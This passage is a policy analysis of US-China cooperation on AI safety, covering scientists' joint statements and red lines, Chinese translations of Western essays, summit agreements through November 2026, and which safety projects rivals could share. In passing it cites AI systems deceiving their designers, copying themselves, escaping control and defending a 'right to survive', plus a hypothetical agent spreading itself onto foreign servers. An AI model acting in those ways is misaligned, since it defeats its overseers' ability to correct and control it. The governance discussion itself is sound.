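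The most radical demand came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The institute's newsletter lists Yao among the signatories, and The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin. More than 71,000 people have signed.

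The statement from the fifth IDAIS meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, is mostly about people who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. Loss of control appears only near the end, among the "broader set of risks ahead". Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the statement in Chinese and English. The scientists expected terrorists, criminals and lone individuals with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted a legal compact under which dangerous models would be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. They gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. Yao and Zhang both signed, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

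### Where values enter the wording

The Beijing statement is the most strictly limited to control and catastrophe. It doesn't mention human rights, ethics or political values. Its red line on deception covers deceiving designers and regulators but not the public, and its rule on copying requires human approval without specifying whose. The word "unduly" does require a value judgment, since someone has to decide how much influence an AI system ought to have.

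The scientists had been less careful at Ditchley, where they wrote that advanced AI must be aligned with its designer's intent "as well as appropriate norms and values". The Chinese version drops "appropriate" and says "social norms and values" (社会规范与价值观). A Chinese official could easily read core socialist values into the Chinese phrase, just as a Western reader could read human rights into the English one. Neither had to object, because the statement was not binding. In a treaty, the phrase would cause the same trouble as *anquan*.

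In Shanghai, the organisers mentioned values again, but more vaguely. Their announcement described the aim as AI that remains controllable and aligned with "human intentions and values", which implies that humanity has a single set of them.

Some Chinese scientists have also endorsed texts that mention rights. The preamble to the superintelligence statement lists losses of "freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among people's concerns, although the demand refers only to safety, control and public support. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, lists "systematic human rights violations" alongside engineered pandemics, and Zeng Yi provided a quotation supporting it. So rights language does not automatically deter Chinese signatories. However, neither text accuses a particular government, and Chinese scientists would find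 it much harder to sign one that named China.

The London statement doesn't refer to human values in general, but it recommends methods that censors can also use. To stop people from making pathogens, the scientists want developers to filter training data, train models to refuse to help, monitor use and check users' identities.

The two versions of the London statement also differ. In English, a footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and others "with intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities". The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and economic gain. Beijing could fit a group of dissidents into the Chinese definition more easily than into the English one. The difference may only reflect loose wording, since the English version also puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives,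 while the Chinese version puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Scientists can accept such discrepancies in a statement, but lawyers could not accept them in a treaty.

Chinese scientific bodies raise political issues alongside control of AI when they write alone. Three days before the London meeting opened, 16 national associations, including the China Computer Federation, released an initiative on AI governance. According to *New initiative advocates for global AI governance* (Jiang, 2026), the associations want AI to remain under human control and warn of loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape". In the same document, they ask AI developers to uphold common human values and respect countries' different social systems, and they oppose "technological hegemony". The joint texts may therefore leave politics out because Chinese and foreign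 scientists have to sign them together, not because Chinese scientists have agreed to treat control as a separate subject.

### The people who sign

A few names recur. The table gives their main posts and the joint statements they have signed.

| Name | Posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | All five IDAIS statements; superintelligence |
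| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Extinction risk; all five IDAIS statements; superintelligence |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; member of a UN advisory body on AI | Extinction risk; Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua; adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
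| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |

Zhang Ya-Qin's entry is uncertain because IDAIS leaves him off its Venice list, while *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from its partner FAR.AI, marks him as a signatory.

The lists for the first four IDAIS meetings contain only about 25 people from mainland China, and nine of the 13 who signed in Beijing also signed at another meeting. Some signatories have been staff of the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that supports the dialogues, and Yao heads one of the institutes that hosted the Shanghai meeting. The hosts choose whom to invite, and people who think the subject is overblown are unlikely to come. Unanimity among those who attend shows that agreement across the two countries is possible, but it does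 not show what most Chinese AI researchers think.

A signature also does not bind the signer's employer. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines and its chief scientist signed in Venice. A year later, the company's chatbot was still giving Party-approved answers about Taiwan, which the red lines permit. Zhipu is an example of how a company can accept the language of AI control without loosening its political controls. The signatures do not show how seriously Zhipu tests its models for self-replication.

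### What experts say elsewhere

Researchers can avoid the problem of invitations by looking at what experts say on other occasions. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin searched in Simplified Chinese for the common term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to find further search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and senior academics who regularly advise them. They followed a similar procedure for the United States, focusing on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

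The Chinese results go beyond the IDAIS circle. Fang Binxing, the computer scientist widely known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. His case shows that someone committed to political control can also worry about losing control of AI. The American results include nearly the same fear in Bengio's warning to a Senate committee about an AI that acquires the goal of preserving itself.

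But Wasil and Durgin also found both subjects in one document. In 2024, the standards committee TC260 told developers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. In the same requirements, it told them to suspend any user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

A large limitation of the study, which its authors acknowledge, is that they looked for statements recognising extreme risks but did not try to measure how common such statements were. Such a search will find worried experts in any country that has some, so it can't show the balance of opinion in either country.

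Private talks are another source of evidence. In a Track II dialogue, experts from two countries meet without representing their governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes one such meeting, held off the record in Beijing over four days that October and attended by former officials and specialists from universities, think tanks and industry. Zhang's *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (2026) reports that scholars from the two countries also launched a research project on guardrails for AI in Beijing in January 2026.

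In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives a rare first-hand account of Track II talks on AI. The talks have covered loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks, confidence-building measures and the clarification of terms. Clarifying terms is sensible because *anquan* is ambiguous. Xiao reports having "personally observed" that many experts on both sides share similar concerns, whatever their political differences.

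Xiao also gives a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on shared values. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may mistake a malfunction in another country's AI for a deliberate attack. Both sides would therefore gain from a channel for reporting major incidents.

Xiao's account is weak evidence, though. It names no participants and describes no disagreements, and Xiao was trying to persuade readers, shortly before Donald Trump's visit to China, that AI safety belonged on the agenda. Xiao also asks Washington not to view every aspect of AI governance as ideological competition, but lists large-scale disinformation among the risks that cross borders, and the two governments would be unlikely to agree on what counts as disinformation. Because these talks depend on discretion, outsiders cannot check whether values came up and disrupted the discussion.

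Dong, another author published by Xiao's centre, is more candid about the difficulty. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* urges Chinese, American and other scientists to work together on verifying safety, including through checks that don't expose a model's weights. But Dong thinks it would be "naive" to expect verification to take politics out of technology altogether, citing where red lines are placed and where test data comes from. Shared testing could run into this problem, since two laboratories can agree that models must not deceive their operators and still argue over whose examples of deception to use.

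### Western warnings in Chinese translation

Chinese editors have to decide how to handle Western writing that treats runaway AI and the Chinese Communist Party as two parts of one danger. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, examined their choices in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four essays predicting superintelligence within a few years. The essays were Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter one another from building superintelligence; *AI 2027*, a scenario of a US–China race; and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

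The coverage was mostly calm and fair. Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essays' content. But only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and for Amodei's essay only 18% did. Duff estimated that articles about *AI 2027* and articles about Amodei's essay each had more than a million readers in total.

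The cuts were often precise. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat, while keeping the general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". The technology outlet AI Era published a shortened timeline of *AI 2027* that left out everything about China.

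Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these choices themselves. The original essays are freely accessible in mainland China, and some sources did discuss the passages about China. One likely motive is fear of the censor, and another is that readers are more interested in technology than in geopolitics.

Whatever their motive, these editors separated control from disputed politics and kept a recognisable account of loss of control. This is good evidence that separating the two can work as a basis for dialogue. Duff concludes that American and Chinese participants in official or unofficial talks can probably skip the introduction to the main risks and discuss what to do about them.

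However, this method relied on deletion, which can mislead readers. Amodei treats AI-enabled tyranny as one of the catastrophes to prevent and names the Party as a likely perpetrator. A Chinese official who reads only the trimmed version may believe that Americans who worry about AI catastrophe mean roughly what Beijing does. The misunderstanding could last until someone tries to write a definition into an agreement.

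### Do the signatories influence Beijing?

None of the signatories can commit China to anything, but some advise people who can. A Carnegie Endowment analysis calls Xue Lan an important external adviser to the State Council and places Xue, Fu Ying and Yao among the leading figures of the China AI Safety and Development Association. In June 2025, Carnegie still considered the association's exact relationship with the government unclear. The next month, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission said publicly that institutions had set it up "with the support of the government", which Concordia AI describes as the first such confirmation.

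The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing dialogue. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this is the organisers' account, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to much. In July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has signed several of the statements, met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. According to the official summary, Chen promised to coordinate development with safety, but the summary doesn't specify which risks they discussed.

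Some of the scientists' ideas have appeared in Chinese technical work. Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers signed in Venice and Shanghai, published a framework with Concordia AI in 2025 that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and strategic deception. The scientists had proposed much the same arrangement in Venice, with early-warning thresholds below the Beijing red lines. But the laboratory's director had already suggested yellow and red lines in July 2024, between the Beijing and Venice meetings, so the scientists and the laboratory may have influenced each other.

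The evidence that these statements influenced China's leaders is suggestive at best. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American non-profit that wants international limits on AI, sets warnings by Yao, Zeng and Xue beside Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The similar wording doesn't show who persuaded whom. Zheng Nanning, an engineer, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned that July that an AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. He is not on IDAIS's lists for the first four meetings. If China's leaders heard the same warning from outside the group, the statements deserve less credit for influencing them, though the concern looks more widely shared.

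The clearest evidence that the signatures had little influence comes from the same month. Two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that works on AI standards, signed the Shanghai statement, which called for verifiable red lines. Within days the academy released a new version of the Chinese companies' pledge on AI *anquan*. Concordia AI notes that the new text includes a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but doesn't define those risks and no longer mentions agents, which the original named. It was evidently easier for the employees to sign a call for red lines as individuals than to get red lines into their institute's own document.

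The American side of the dialogues may have even less access to power. No one on IDAIS's lists for the first four meetings is identified as a serving member of the US government, and several of the best-known Western signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, work in Canada. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted Xue and Zeng on a panel about AI and extinction in April 2026, but he could not negotiate for the administration.

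## The diplomatic record: what the two governments have agreed and refused

The two governments have agreed to much less than the scientists have. Between 2023 and November 2026 they signed a few of the same declarations, held a handful of official talks and promised to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Neither the declarations nor the promise is legally binding. Governments usually give a reason when they reject a text or an offer, so if disputed values were the main obstacle to cooperation on control, the two governments should often have cited them.

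### Declarations before the 2026 summits

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They traced part of the danger to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to Christiano's definition of alignment. They also called for protecting human rights, reducing bias and dealing with deceptive content. China therefore accepted both control and human rights in one document, though it was not obliged to act on either. The next day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading companies on a plan for testing new models before release.

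Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California, and their governments announced a channel for consultation on AI, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recounts. The channel produced one meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, between officials from the White House and the State Department and a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. According to the accounts each side published afterwards, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against US restrictions on their AI industry and asked for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The two governments issued no joint text and set no date for a second meeting.

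The most specific commitment of the Biden years came six months later in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' accounts of the meeting include it. The commitment concerns only control, and a very narrow kind, since neither military was known to want a machine to make that decision.

China has been more selective about broader declarations on military AI. In February 2023 it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a short call for responsible military use of AI, issued at a summit in The Hague. It did not join the Political Declaration that the State Department launched at the same summit, which asks states to make sure they can disengage or deactivate a military system that behaves in unintended ways. In September 2024, at a follow-up summit in Seoul, about sixty countries, including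 the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined, but two months later Xi accepted nearly the same idea from Biden in Lima.

The American position then changed. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States refused. The statement is mostly about access to AI, ethics, jobs, the environment and international cooperation, and has little to do with loss of control. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to the American objection. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship". A year later, both the United States and China declined to sign the declaration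 of a third summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain.

| Text | United States | China | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed | Responsible use, in general terms |
| Political Declaration on military AI, February 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join | Control, including deactivation |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Control and values |
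| Two UN General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | Proposed the March text, co-sponsored the July text | Co-sponsored the March text, proposed the July text | Development, access and values |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Signed | Declined | Control and international law |
| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Control of nuclear weapons |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed | Values, access and cooperation |
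| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Responsible use and human responsibility |

China signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN that calls for respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, but it stayed out of two military texts that called for human control. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if disputed values had decided the outcomes. The forum and the sponsor seem to explain more than the subject does, although the military texts also contained many other provisions that the Chinese army might have disliked. The pattern may also arise partly because signing a sentence about human rights constrains Beijing little when nobody will check, whereas a promise about weapons could limit what its armed forces build.

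### Beijing, May 2026

Official talks on AI stopped for two years after Geneva and restarted with Donald Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without one.

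The two governments described the visit very differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents it as a set of benefits for American workers, farmers and industry, and frames the relationship as one of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the American and Chinese records and concludes that the two sides meant different things by the phrase. Washington was promoting deals, while Beijing was setting out a doctrine. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

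Ambiguity of this kind is enough to start a conversation. Specialists in China were fairly hopeful. Fudan University (2026) considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the visit had given the subject a more pragmatic framework. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists in US–China technology ties from Stanford's DigiChina, was more doubtful about the promise of the new channels.

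Four months passed before officials met. On 4 September Reuters reported that the US Treasury would lead the talks in the middle of the month. They would be the two countries' first official discussions solely about AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

The choice of the Treasury mattered because it also negotiates tariffs with China. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, had argued that the talks must stay separate from the economic contest, so that nobody could trade promises about catastrophic risk for a tariff truce or access to chips (Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). The governments instead held the first exchange within the trade consultations, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, as China Media Group's global news radio service reported. China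 Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges in those consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive, standard diplomatic language that could describe almost any meeting.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. In opening remarks quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters afterwards that they "didn't spend that much time talking about it".

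At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both agreements on Friday in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing released its own list on Saturday, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it in full. AI is the seventh of the eight items.

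ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) places the American and Chinese passages side by side, and they are nearly identical. In both, the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and there will be a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Neither text mentions human rights, socialism, censorship or political values, and neither mentions loss of control.

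The clearest difference between the two texts is the dialogue's name, which is "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Trump had announced that week that his administration would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text does not use it, and the Chinese-language original has the ordinary word for AI, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能). When journalists asked about the American change, China's foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the term, replying that it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

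The name matters because it affects the subject of the talks. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and a dialogue about such systems would be largely about control. The administration uses the word for all AI, so the American label doesn't limit the agenda in that way, and the Chinese label certainly doesn't. A commentary from China Economic Net, a state-run site, shows how broad "risks related to AI" can be. It begins with false information, privacy, discrimination by algorithms and malicious misuse. It mentions the limits of AI's use, whether systems are safe and controllable, and how to handle sudden dangers only later, among the subjects on which the dialogue should build consensus. An American official would find much of this acceptable, but "false information" could bring in disputes about Taiwan or Xinjiang.

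The agreement also leaves open what counts as an "incident", which made it easier to reach. Berkowitz points out that the kinds of incident and the kinds of notification are both unclear. Both governments would probably count an AI agent that escaped from an American company and began copying itself onto Chinese servers. If an American chatbot spread material about the Tiananmen protests inside China, Beijing might count that too, but Washington would not.

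Values do appear in the Chinese record, but in the general description of the relationship. The White House's May text based "strategic stability" on "fairness and reciprocity", while China's September list has "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, told China Media Group's radio service that "respect" means respecting each other's social system, path of development and core interests. In official Chinese usage, core interests include Taiwan and the Party's rule. On this reading, China wants its political system accepted as a condition of the whole relationship, including the part about AI, and does not need to raise it again under item seven. The Americans seem less attached to the word "respect". Their fact sheet's title uses "fair and reciprocal", and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity".

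According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This agreement is separate from AI in the Chinese list.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the third summit, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said that it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On Phoenix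 Television's website, 凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported the same plans to Chinese readers without apparent alarm.

Both of Bessent's topics fall within loss-of-control alignment or close to it, and neither requires agreement about what a model should say. But exchanging best practices is less than shared testing, because two laboratories can describe how they test for deception without running any tests together.

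Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit (Ng, 2026, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three accounts of what they agreed on AI differ slightly.

The Chinese account is the most cautious and mentions no new agreement on AI. In the official Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and to keep it under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Even in the Chinese report, then, each leader keeps his own word for the technology. Xi raises Taiwan in a separate passage and does not connect it with AI.

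The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He ranked this among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relays the interview from Reuters.

The third account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump described a strong shared interest in superintelligence but said they had not gone into its definition. BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than the other two accounts. The "minimum guardrails" may be another name for the military commitment, since Bessent's version also included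 unspecified "other safeguards".

If Beijing confirms the military commitment, it will be the broadest promise about control that the two governments have made to each other. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, while this commitment would cover every major military action. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. The commitment also covers only what commanders choose to delegate, which is one part of loss of control. A military system could need a human's approval before firing and still resist an attempt to shut it down.

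The commitment is useful to the separation thesis because it requires little agreement on values. The two governments can agree that a person should make the decision to start a war without approving of each other's wars. Bessent made much the same point when he said that the agreement had "nothing to do" with competition.

It is unclear whether the November session of the SI Dialogue took place. Both governments had announced it, and Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance it. But neither Xinhua's report of the summit nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session or any result from one. This is weak evidence that officials did not meet, because they may have met without announcing it, or treated talks on the margins of the summit as the exchange, much as they had used the trade consultations in September. Neither report gives any basis for saying that the two sides have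 begun to exchange testing methods.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the fourth planned meeting between Trump and Xi in 2026. AI will have to compete with trade for time there, since the leaders still have to settle tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to a truce that expires on 10 January. A consultant in Shenzhen told Ng that the two sides might prefer to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. The Qiushi essay recommended a similar order, with the difficult subjects last.

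### The reasons for going no further

Trump gave his main reason the day after Xi's visit ended, saying of AI, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added that the leader in a race does not open up its work to the other side (ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). De Luca-Baratta's joint institute would be this kind of integration. Trump's objection would apply even if the institute's researchers never worked on political questions, and it would apply equally to a democratic rival that was catching up.

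His second reason is that he dislikes regulation in general. Trump also said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and compared fears about AI with what he considers hoaxes, such as global warming. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The administration had already told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

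The most direct Chinese warning came before the September talks, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The account often serves as an informal outlet for official thinking, though it does not speak for the government. Thorbecke thinks that officials share this fear of containment because they have watched Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. Xi had made a similar complaint in his July speech, about stretching the concept of national security too far.

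American policy keeps giving grounds for that fear. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An official in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether Bessent, while negotiating about shared risks, considered China's progress one of them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip restrictions first among the things that could test the improved relations.

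China also wants more say over who writes the rules for AI. Thorbecke notes that China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two UN initiatives. Because Washington will not accept rules from such bodies and Beijing rejects those that Washington writes with its friends, the two governments can talk directly more easily than they can join a common institution.

Despite its warnings, Beijing has not asked anyone to slow down. Rao reported that it dismissed calls from American companies and researchers for a slower pace. The closest state media has come to endorsing one is Diao's remark that the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to manage the "pace and direction" of AI's development, but Diao is an academic and the phrase may mean very little. China has an obvious reason to be reluctant, since a country that is behind would be agreeing to stay behind.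 That reluctance then becomes an American argument against slowing down. When Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, he pointed to the danger that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) presents distrust as the central obstacle to cooperation. Thorbecke quotes Sheehan's warning that, without some visibility into each other's work, leaders "will understandably assume the worst". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they have also declared how much they value AI for competing with each other, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

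The table collects the reasons that officials, or people close to them, have given since 2024.

| Reason | From the American side | From the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| The race | Trump: the United States is "leading by a lot" | None stated |
| Dislike of regulation | Vance in Paris; Trump in September and in Shenzhen | None stated |
| Chip and technology controls | None stated | Delegation in Geneva; Qiushi essay |
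| Distrust of the other's motives | Misuse of AI, raised in Geneva; Bessent on cyberattacks | Yuyuan Tantian on containment |
| Who writes the rules | Rejection of global governance at the UN | Preference for the UN in Geneva; Qiushi essay |
| Disputed values | Vance in Paris on bias and censorship | Qiushi essay on a "single value standard" |

Disputed values are one of the six rows, with one clear example on each side. Vance's example came in a speech about AI policy in general, at a summit whose statement hardly touched on control. The Qiushi author blamed the export of values for holding up joint risk assessment, but also blamed export controls and exclusive clubs. The American complaint in Geneva might be a third example if "misuse" meant surveillance and censorship, but the Americans did not say so publicly. There are no reports of either side refusing a proposal about loss of control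 because it objects to what the other country's models say about Taiwan.

This is reasonably good evidence for the separation thesis, but it could mislead in two ways. First, the distrust in the row on distrust may itself come partly from disputed values. Americans worry about a Chinese lead in AI partly because of what the Party would do with it, and they would worry less about a Canadian lead. Chinese officials suspect that Washington wants their political system to fail. If values do contribute to the distrust, separating the two kinds of alignment would remove a topic from the agenda without removing the suspicion.

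The other difficulty is that the two governments have hardly tested the thesis. They have agreed to exchange views, to open a channel for incidents they have not defined and, by Bessent's account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Disagreements about values have no reason to come up until someone has to write a definition, choose a test question or let in an inspector. Their absence from the early talks could mean that values do not matter for control, or only that the talks have not yet reached the stage where they would.

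The record therefore supports the thesis most firmly for official dialogue, which the two countries have started without settling any question of values. The American side expects shared testing, but no result has been reported. Joint research on training methods faces Trump's objection to sharing anything while the United States is ahead, which is unrelated to censorship. The commitments both governments have accepted, on nuclear weapons and perhaps on military decisions generally, leave each free to build the most powerful AI it can. A treaty requiring every advanced system to pass a shutdown test before release would limit that freedom. Trump's stated opposition to global rules would apply to such a treaty even if it mentioned no political values.

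## Which projects rivals could share: risk assessments and precedents

Trump's objection to sharing AI work with China covers all joint projects, but some give away much more than others. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues tried to work out which ones in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They count both coordination and collaboration as cooperation. Countries coordinate when they announce shared goals and pursue them separately, as 27 nations and the European Union did in a statement at Seoul in 2024. Countries collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in testing an OpenAI model before its release.

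American and Chinese researchers already collaborate without much help from their governments. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since, though the count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. A paper with co-authors in both China and Britain counts once for each country. The figures show that scientists find the work worthwhile, but not whether it helped either country's security. Bucknall and colleagues also mention Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere.

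Universities and companies already screen such partnerships. They check collaborators against sanctions lists, for example, and look for military links. But few of these checks consider what is peculiar to the technology, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest asking whether a project on AI safety poses any of four risks:

1. It could advance AI capabilities globally. Safety research sometimes makes models perform better too, as it did with RLHF.
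2. It could help the rival more. A country in the lead may fear that its partner will use the results, or knowledge picked up along the way, to catch up.
3. It could expose secrets. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know a lot about that infrastructure.
4. It could give openings for harm. A partner might hide a backdoor in shared software, or misuse computers that the other side provided.

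They then apply these questions to verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and conclude that verification and protocols are the easiest for rivals to share. They don't assess research on training methods, where control and disputed values are hardest to separate.

### Why verification and protocols come out best

A verification mechanism is a technical procedure for checking another party's claim about its AI systems or computing hardware. For example, a company might claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, or used only a certain amount of computing power. Checking a specific claim usually reveals less than an open-ended search would. Knowing how to prove the size of a training run is also unlikely to help anyone build a better model.

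The partners can limit what a rival learns by agreeing in advance what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The treaty is a little discouraging as a precedent, since the United States and Russia have both left it.

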